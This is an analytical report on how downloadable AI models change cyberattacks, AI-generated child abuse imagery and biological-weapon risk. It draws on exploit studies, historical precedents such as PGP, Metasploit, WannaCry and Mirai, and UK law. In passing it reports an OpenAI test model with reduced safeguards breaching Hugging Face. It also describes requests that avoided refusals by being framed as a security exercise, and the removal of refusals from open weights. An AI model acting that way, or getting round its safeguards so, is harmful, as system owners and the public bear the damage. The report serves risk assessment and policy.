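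The models that breached Hugging Face were closed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, among others, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The breach therefore isn't evidence about the use of open weights in attacks, but it shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents at the company that holds them.

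Defenders blocked by a guardrail have an alternative to public weights. Since May, Anthropic has let verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. A company that signed up in time might not need GLM-5.2, but it would still have to send its attack data to somebody else. Smaller organisations would struggle to copy Hugging Face and run GLM-5.2 themselves, because the model takes up about 380 GB even at four bits per parameter. One reader of the disclosure suggested spreading it across four DGX Spark desktops, which have 512 GB between them. Another asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming GPU, would be good enough. That question matters more to a small hospital or town council, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

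### Exploits from published fixes

Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap. During this gap, attackers can use what the fix reveals to attack people who don't have it yet. This used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

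Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Claude models 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. It built the first in just under an hour, when users would still have had to wait 18 days for the corrected version of Firefox. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and no other model built more than one. The researchers then gave the models 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each, and the other models built none.

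These tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The Firefox exploits worked against only one component of the browser, and the researchers had turned off Claude's safeguards. An attacker also has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection.

In October, Epoch AI's researchers tested the whole browser using GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that they gave the model up to 48 hours for each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It could use only information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions, GLM-5.3 produced attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

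The $1,000 leaves out most of the expense. Epoch's team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and many early experiments. Spread over 50 weekly releases, that sum would add about $2,000 to the cost of each attack, which a criminal group could afford. Someone who wanted to attack Firefox only once would have to pay nearly the whole sum, unless they could prepare more cheaply. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

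The same model failed against Chrome after the team had spent a similar amount. Epoch doesn't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic's researchers had already used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to exploit a known Chrome flaw, although experts guided that attempt. Epoch makes no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. The experiment measured how cheaply an attacker can use published fixes, not how many flaws the same model could help Mozilla remove.

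Epoch used hosted copies of GLM-5.3. Its requests triggered no refusals or safeguards from any provider, even though they looked much like a real attacker's apart from a note calling them a security exercise. Hosts can detect misuse only if they monitor requests, and these hosts evidently did not monitor them closely.

A home computer would struggle to do the same work in time. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. A desktop that processed 1,000 tokens a second would need 25 days to process them, and Firefox now gets an update every week. The work could take much less time than that, because GLM-5.3 may cost more per token and a computer can reuse text that the model has already read. But the attacker would also have to use a smaller, weaker model than Epoch did.

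### How long a machine is exposed

Suppose that a fix takes f days to reach a machine and that an attacker needs x days to turn it into an exploit. The machine is then exposed to that exploit for

f − x days

or not at all if the attacker is slower than the fix. The table compares an attacker who needs a month with one who needs a day. The 19 days are the median gap for the Firefox fixes in the study by Xiao and colleagues, and the 178 days are RAND's average interval between updates for industrial control systems.

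| Software | Days until the fix arrives | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly updates | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Firefox in early 2026 | 19 | 0 | 18 |
| Industrial controller | 178 | 148 | 177 |

AI has removed the protection browser users once had from most exploits of this kind. The controller was already exposed for five months, and a faster attacker adds only one more month. The falling cost of exploits is a greater concern for its owner, because attackers can now exploit flaws that were never worth a specialist's time. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used at least one to take full control of the machine.

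Mozilla and Google have moved to weekly browser updates, but that is still too slow to stop an attacker who needs only two days. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This is difficult for open-source projects, where volunteers discuss changes in public. It may also be less effective than it used to be. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the fix was public. According to a comment under the post, the maintainer works on the OCaml programming language and had asked for access to Glasswing. Meanwhile he was using Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, as defenders outside restricted programmes have to do.

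### What attackers have done so far

Recorded attacks show much less effect from AI than laboratory results would suggest. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. AI could explain the fall, although the fastest attacks did not become more common. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

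The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number exploited rose by only 10%. VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. Only one of the 14 came from Glasswing. VulnCheck calls the impact of AI "real but modest" and thinks that giving defenders advanced models has so far probably helped them more than attackers.

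That conclusion covers the months when defenders had Mythos Preview and nobody could download GLM-5.3, so it can't show what happened once the head start ended. Evidence of an attack can also take months or years to emerge. Other data look worse for defenders. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. CISA's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, which partly explains the large gap between the two medians. Rapid7 sells security services and benefits from a sense of urgency, although VulnCheck has the same incentive and reached a calmer view.

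Few of the known attacks involve models on criminals' own machines. The security company Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that criminals most often misuse commercial models, through ordinary or stolen accounts, and describes running open models privately as "more aspirational than practical". Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that criminals were investing in private models but complained that these performed worse. Its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that by spring, more skilled attackers were using both commercial and open models, and turned to open or uncensored ones when a commercial model refused. Flashpoint, another security company, sees a broader move to private local systems without safeguards.

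Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software, according to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5. The groups favour DeepSeek's models because the models perform well and are easy to customise. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and groups can use DeepSeek's models through a hosted service as well as on their own machines. The attacks may also have increased for other reasons. Even so, the report suggests that experienced attackers can gain a lot from models well behind the frontier. Recorded Future (2026) likewise found that most AI-assisted attacks in the first half of the year added to existing methods rather than running autonomously.

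All this evidence probably understates local use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) could study 832 malicious accounts because Anthropic hosts its models and can see what its customers do. Nobody has a similar record of what people do with GLM-5.3-Flash at home. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's files, as they did with the hacker in Lawfare's account, but that takes luck or a careless attacker. The complaints about poor performance also date from early 2026, before Z.ai released either version of GLM-5.3, so they are an outdated guide to what criminals can now download.

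### Who is still waiting for a fix

The step that holds back defenders depends on whose software it is:

| Who is at risk | Main obstacle now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Firefox or Chrome | Shipping fixes before attackers can use them | Weekly updates, against exploits in 12 to 48 hours |
| Users of volunteer-run software | Checking reports and writing fixes | 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws |
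| Offices with centrally managed Windows PCs | Installing fixes | A week to offer a fix to 90% of machines, 11 days to a forced restart |
| Hospitals and utilities | Installing fixes | Fixed maintenance windows, dependence on suppliers, no tolerance for downtime |
| Owners of abandoned devices | Nobody writes fixes | Makers have ended support |

The Windows figures come from Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues consider one of the faster ways to manage updates. Many organisations take far longer. In VulnCheck's data, 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, about 30%, had been public for more than a year. Where a fix existed, the victims of those attacks needed somebody to install it rather than a better model to find the flaw.

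The programmer jyn makes this argument in a post about GLM-5.3-Flash, written soon after its release. Frontier models can find and help repair flaws in the time that remains, but many critical systems need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage. A corrected version of Linux doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. jyn thinks hospitals and local governments are the least likely to find the money for this work and wants governments to fund it. jyn also recommends disconnecting more critical systems from the internet and updating them in person, which would keep out most remote attackers but make each update slower and more expensive.

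US federal agencies now have stricter deadlines for fixing software flaws. VulnCheck describes a CISA directive that gives them as little as three days to fix the most dangerous ones, such as those attackers are already exploiting. The directive doesn't cover hospitals or most utilities, and many of them couldn't meet such a deadline without help from their suppliers. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix arriving in time, including safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs. A small hospital can adopt some of these without waiting for a supplier.

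A second CISA directive covers network devices, such as routers and firewalls, that their makers no longer support. Owners can only replace or disconnect these devices.

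## What earlier cybersecurity contests show

Governments and security experts argued about software that could be freely copied long before anyone could download a language model. Five cases are relevant to locally run models: American export controls on encryption, public hacking tools, automated searches for software flaws, a leaked government exploit, and a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) whose code one of its creators published.

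### Encryption and the export laws

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email. Zimmermann recalls in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that a Senate bill had proposed making manufacturers give the government a way to read encrypted messages. He wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it could be made illegal. US law classed encryption software as a munition and banned its export without a licence, but PGP spread around the world anyway. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case without charges in January 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* cites critics who thought the law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide.

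Officials feared that encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence, and they hoped the controls would at least delay its spread. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), whose history *Doomed to Repeat History* openly sides with the campaign for encryption, explain that the rules generally limited exported products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in about 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would take the same computer about 2,300 years.

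American export controls on encryption led large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Lotus, to remove or weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. Some firms sold the weaker version at home too because making two versions was expensive. But the controls couldn't stop other people from writing equivalent software. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. One forecast put the American economy's losses from the controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

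The rules also produced odd results. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press then published the whole source code of PGP as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read.

Daniel Bernstein sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had developed as a doctoral student. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The ruling did not survive as a precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it for a rehearing, the government changed its rules, and the case went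 back to the lower court in April 2000.

Even if the ruling had stood, it would apply awkwardly to model weights. The judges stressed that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program translates it. But a computer can run weights, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them.

The government had announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January, let anyone post free encryption code online without a review, as long as they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. Under the rule, posting the code did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, although people there could download it.

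For locally run models, the case suggests that a government can slow companies that sell products but can't control a file that people already have. It also suggests that restrictions can harm defenders for a long time. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s.

But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the government stood to lose its ability to eavesdrop. A capable AI model can also break into computer systems, so the fact that ending controls on encryption turned out well is weak evidence that ending controls on models would too.

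### SATAN and Metasploit

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. *What SATAN Is* (1995), taken from their announcement, says the program reported problems and taught administrators how to fix them, but did not exploit them. Newspapers were alarmed anyway, and *Quotes about SATAN*, a page of reactions, quotes the Oakland Tribune comparing the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses".

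Some defenders prepared for SATAN's release. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995) reports that administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to start scanning their own network hours before the program came out. Two days later, Christopher Klaus, who made a competing scanner, joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) that the internet had survived. He doubted that many hackers would use SATAN, partly because it needed 32 megabytes of memory and had crashed on a machine with 16.

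Yearly counts of reported incidents did not surge either. The CERT Coordination Center, which handled reports of break-ins from across the internet, counted 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3%. Howard (1998) reconstructed the centre's records in *Security Incidents on the Internet* and found a slight fall in 1995, after growth of at least 41% in every earlier year. Growth of 41% would have raised the centre's own count to about 3,300 in 1995.

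The slowdown is weak evidence that SATAN did no harm. CERT attributed it partly to victims who had begun reporting to other response teams or handling incidents themselves, and partly to its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports described one large incident. It also warned that its counts did not show how sophisticated intruders' toolkits had become. Still, an attack on the scale newspapers had imagined would have been hard to miss.

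Metasploit was more dangerous because it included working exploits. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) describes writing it while working for a firm that tested clients' security by attacking them. The first version came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Few people noticed it, and most of those who did disliked it. By the time the security company Rapid7 bought the project six years later, thousands of professionals relied on it. In *Portrait*, a profile on Linux.com, Moore argues that making exploits available to everyone will always benefit defenders in the long term.

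### Whether public tools increased attacks

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, searched four years of data for signs of Metasploit. The data came from honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks on them, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. The researchers first ran Metasploit's exploits against their own decoy to learn what traces each one left, then looked for matching traces in the data.

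The researchers expected attacks to rise slowly after each exploit was released, as word spread among "script kiddies", novices who run other people's tools. Instead, attacks peaked about a day after the release and almost disappeared within another day or two. Some began before the release, so a few attackers evidently already had the exploit. The researchers concluded that the attackers were a small number of organised people who scanned the whole internet as soon as they could.

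Part of that pattern comes from the method. The main analysis included only groups of attacks that had peaked within five days of a release, so it would have excluded a slow build-up among novices over several weeks. A looser filter gave a similar curve but added only 80 groups to the roughly 2,000 already selected. Honeypots of this kind also miss attackers who choose their targets carefully.

Later research on published exploits covers far more machines. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* examined flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for others, although Moore's supporters might hope that early code would hurry defenders. Among flaws that attackers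 did exploit, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity.

Researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws, so that last figure can't show how much of the activity the code caused. Public code existed for 6.5% of all flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% both had public code and were exploited. So attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without. But roughly two-thirds of the flaws they exploited had no public code, so attackers clearly had other sources. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* gives a similar proportion.

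Two studies measured how publishing flaws affects the total volume of attacks. Publishing tools involves a similar trade-off. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more targets but did not change their total volume. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* used security alerts from 960 companies and found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the volume.

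On this evidence, publishing attack information makes attacks come sooner and spread further, but nobody has shown that it increases the total number of attacks. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, likewise found very little evidence for either side of the dispute over public tools, although attackers were increasingly using them. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, probably because security staff were overstretched. This is worrying for defenders in 2026 because AI has made such periods normal.

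### Fuzzing at Google's expense

Fuzzing finds flaws by feeding a program enormous numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Anyone can do it, including criminals. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz important open-source software on its own computers, partly in response to Heartbleed. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was running 10 trillion tests a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security flaws. By 2025 Google had counted about 13,000 security flaws and 50,000 other bugs in around 1,000 projects.

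Defenders gained more than attackers from this dual-use technique because of how Google used it. The service sends each bug report privately to the maintainers and gives them time to fix the bug before publishing the report. It also keeps testing as the code changes, so it can catch new flaws soon after a programmer adds them. An attacker could run the same tests but would have to pay for the computing and would be searching software that Google had already tested.

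The case is good evidence that defenders can use automated search on a large scale, but weaker evidence for open weights. A rich company's datacentre mattered most, and a closed model can supply the same kind of help. Fuzzing also gives an attacker only part of what an AI model can, because it produces an input that crashes a program, and somebody with considerable skill still has to work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the exploit.

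Fuzzing also left many flaws in place. Firefox's developers had fuzzed their browser heavily for years, but AI still found hundreds of security bugs in it in 2026.

### EternalBlue and the uninstalled patch

EternalBlue was an exploit for Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used for more than five years. Somebody obtained it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, apparently after the agency warned it.

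On 12 May, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded $300 or more to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Estimates of the total damage ran as high as $4 billion.

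NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

The Cyentia Institute's data give a sense of how many machines might remain exposed in such a case. It found that organisations fix half of their flaws in Microsoft and Google products in about 22 days, but need about 900 days for Linux and the business software SAP. If machines receive a patch at a constant rate and half have it after h days, the share still without it after t days is

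0.5<sup>t/h</sup>

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Unpatched if h = 22 | Unpatched if h = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | EternalBlue leaks | 31 | 38% | 98% |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 16% | 96% |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 4% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from 2017, and the middle column is probably too optimistic because careful organisations patch first, and those that remain patch more slowly than average. Even 4% left unpatched would have been enough for NotPetya, because it also stole passwords from a computer's memory with a modified version of Mimikatz, a public hacking tool. It could then use passwords from one unpatched machine to enter patched ones.

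Supporters of central control can point out that the exploit did far more damage after it leaked than while only the NSA held it. Critics can reply that the NSA failed to prevent the leak despite its long experience of keeping secrets. The weights of a closed model could also be stolen.

### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and took over cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Three young Americans wrote it and used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. In September they hit the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits a second, one of the largest attacks known at the time.

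On 30 September one of the three published the source code, probably to make it harder to prove that they had written it. Other people soon built their own versions. On 21 October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that directed internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many users. In late November the number of infected devices briefly reached about 600,000. That month, a new variant that exploited a weakness in routers disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

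Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but their arrest did not stop the copies. A variant named Satori appeared at the end of that year, and many others followed. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare measured an attack of 29.7 terabits a second from Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai. That is almost 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs.

Mirai is the most discouraging of the five cases for defenders. Many of the devices had no practical way to receive an update, and some had passwords that their owners couldn't change. Restarting a device removed the infection, but another copy of Mirai could reinfect it within minutes. The owners also had little reason to act, since their cameras kept working and the attacks were aimed at other people. Better AI models would not have changed any of this. Websites survived mainly by paying companies such as Cloudflare to absorb the traffic.

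The United Kingdom's ban on selling consumer devices with universal default passwords took effect in April 2024, more than seven years after the code came out. It did not cover devices people already owned.

### Scarce skill

Most attackers have lacked skill, which may explain why public tools did less harm than people feared. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a reliable exploit, break in, avoid detection and make money from the result, and few people can do all of that or hire others who can. If much of the protection came from this lack of skill, past cases are a poor guide to a world in which anyone can run a model that supplies it.

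Moore's account of why he wrote Metasploit supports this explanation. Public exploits were typically useless to professionals because they were written for one particular system and lacked the information needed to adapt them. A novice could download one and still not get it to work. Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) found that unsophisticated attackers use public tools to replace research they can't do themselves, while advanced groups use them to save effort for other things. Even a state-backed group can lack skill. The group behind WannaCry left what amounted to an off switch in its code, and a researcher triggered it within hours by registering a web address he found there.

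The cost of skilled work also limited how many flaws were worth exploiting. Specialists in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit. At $1,000 a day, that exploit would cost $22,000, and an attacker who made $100 from each victim would need 220 victims to break even. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox would cost about $3,000 each if an attacker spread the cost of preparation over a year of releases, which would lower the break-even number to 30. The daily rate and the income per victim are invented, but cheaper exploits make small groups of victims worth attacking, such as the users of a little-used program for dentists.

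Defenders could also recognise public tools. One early user said SATAN showed up "like a rock concert" in the logs of the machines it scanned. Litvak built a program that detects code from public hacking tools in new malicious software, and proposed using the matches to catch attackers who rely on those tools. This works less well if each attacker has a model that can write the same function differently every time.

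However, scarce skill can't be the whole explanation. Metasploit provided free, ready-made exploits for years, yet Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found no large number of novices using it. Attackers did not exploit most flaws that had public exploit code. Many people who could carry out an attack probably don't want to, fear arrest, or have no way to collect the money. Others don't need an exploit because they can use a stolen password. Mirai did great damage with a list of passwords and modest programming.

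This suggests that capable local models will increase attacks most on tasks where skill was the main obstacle, such as adapting an exploit to an unusual system. They should matter less for crimes that were already easy. The modest effect of AI in VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 fits this, although those figures predate the strongest open-weight models.

### Years of adaptation, months of lag

Defenders adapted in most of these cases. Strong encryption became a normal part of online banking and shopping, professionals adopted the tools that newspapers had warned about, and programs such as Windows and Firefox began updating automatically. These are good precedents for people who expect defenders to cope with local models.

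But adaptation took years. More than eight years passed between the release of PGP and the rule that let people post encryption code freely. Google launched OSS-Fuzz more than two and a half years after the discovery of Heartbleed. Open-weight models that lag the frontier by four months could catch up with eight successive advances in that second period. AI can shorten parts of the response, as it did when Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in a month, but it can't make a hospital replace its equipment or a parliament pass a law much faster.

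The damage was also very uneven. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage would be a small sum per person if spread across all the world's computer users, but Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. WannaCry's victims in England included patients who had no say in which version of Windows their hospital ran. Defences adapted across software as a whole, but that did little for those harmed in the meantime.

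Few organisations can produce a capable AI model, which makes central control more practical than it was for these earlier programs. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, two people wrote SATAN, one started Metasploit and three made Mirai. No government could have watched everyone able to write such software. PGP is therefore a good precedent for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which people have already downloaded, but a poor one for its successor, which someone still has to train and decide to publish.

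## Biological weapons and abuse imagery, where no patch exists

When defenders find a flaw in a program, they can fix it, and an attacker who relied on it has to start again. No similar fix exists for a child whose face an offender has put into abuse images, and no government can make its population immune to a new virus in a week. Giving defenders a model as good as the attackers' therefore helps much less against these harms than it does in software. Offenders already make abuse images on home computers, while the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and trials rather than attacks.

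### Abuse images made at home

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes how offenders adapt general image models with small add-on files, some made from photographs of real victims. They can do this on an ordinary laptop or desktop, and the files work offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single dark-web forum.

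The charity's counts for the past two full years show how quickly the material changed:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise given in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the last row comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The total rose only modestly because the number of images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to 43% of the total. The number of images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

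These figures count what analysts found, so they partly reflect where the analysts looked. They leave out anything people make at home and never share. They also include material from hosted services, such as chatbot sites, so they can't show how much came from private machines. But the tools clearly work on private machines, and keeping the next frontier model closed would have no effect on their use there.

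### What the law can still reach

It was already a crime in the UK to make, possess or share AI-generated abuse images, but not to possess a model adapted to make them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, files and online services. The offence starts on a date that the government sets by regulation, and the official text still listed it as not in force in late August.

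The offence covers only tools that someone has made or adapted to create abuse images, so an ordinary image model remains legal until somebody adapts it for that purpose. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that the offence does not target AI developers. This limit protects people who use image models for harmless purposes, but it also leaves models that could be adapted to create abuse images on consumer computers.

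Police also have to find the files. The Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material, and a scan then takes about 15 seconds. But the scan recognises only images already in a police database, so it misses newly generated ones. Image models on home computers therefore weaken a detection method that also intruded fairly little on privacy. Software that looked for unknown images would have to examine everything on the device.

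Distributors are easier to reach than people who make images in private. The Act creates a second offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for running or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. This offence was also not yet in force in August. A website operator who unknowingly hosts an image-generator commits no offence under the first rule if they remove the file promptly after learning of it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on similar offences for "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

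Large platforms also face stricter rules. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a November press release from the UK's culture department, describes laws that require platforms to remove users as soon as they share abuse material. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulator Ofcom has proposed rules that also cover AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue.

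Other countries have larger gaps. According to the IWF, no US federal law explicitly banned image generators of this kind as of March 2026. American prosecutors can charge someone who produces the images under abuse-material laws if the images show a real child, and under obscenity laws if they don't. But one district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, possessing or distributing models designed to make abuse images, and the IWF was still urging the EU to act when it published its half-year figures.

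A government can therefore still do a good deal after a model's release, but almost entirely against sharing, selling and hosting. Police can't act against private production unless they already have a reason to search the computer. Partial enforcement is still worthwhile because each offence adds to the harm. If the law halves the amount of material in circulation, fewer children will have their images spread or be blackmailed with them.

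### What trials say about help to novices

In biology, the question is how much a model adds to what people can already find online. Two studies from February 2026 tested this by giving some novices access to AI while others had only the internet.

The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only tasks that people can do at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On several tests, novices with AI matched or outperformed human experts.

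The one exception was a long virology exercise, on which the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it 0.582, which is no meaningful difference. The researchers had given everyone the most important paper for that exercise, and they suspect that this removed the advantage. If so, much of AI's help to novices elsewhere was in finding the right information, which matters less to people who already know the literature.

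The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), was a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, by at most 69% to 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

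Only nine people completed the workflow, so the trial can't rule out a considerable effect. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The result is strong evidence that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that it gave them no help.

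The trial is a reasonable guide to what people have recently been able to run at home, but a poor guide to how much the frontier models of December 2026 could help a novice. If the models that run on gaming PCs trail the best models by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch AI estimated, they could match the general ability of mid-2025 models by about the summer of 2026. Small models may still know fewer specialist facts.

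### Open-weight models and their refusals

Large open-weight models are not far behind closed models in biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 74.5% of a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.2 is too large to fit on a gaming GPU.

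The difference in safeguards was larger. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to several models, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

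CAISI tested the American models with their developers' separate filters switched on, as the public would use them. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers, where the only protection was the model's training. This puts GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage, but it is the right comparison for someone choosing between a hosted closed model and downloaded weights. That person could also remove GLM-5.2's remaining refusals, so CAISI treats its results for the model as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

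### Whether laboratory skill is still the obstacle

People who think the danger is exaggerated point out that someone with written instructions from a model still has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate work and notice when it has gone wrong to make a weapon. Biologists learn much of this by practice, and the laboratory trial suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for practice.

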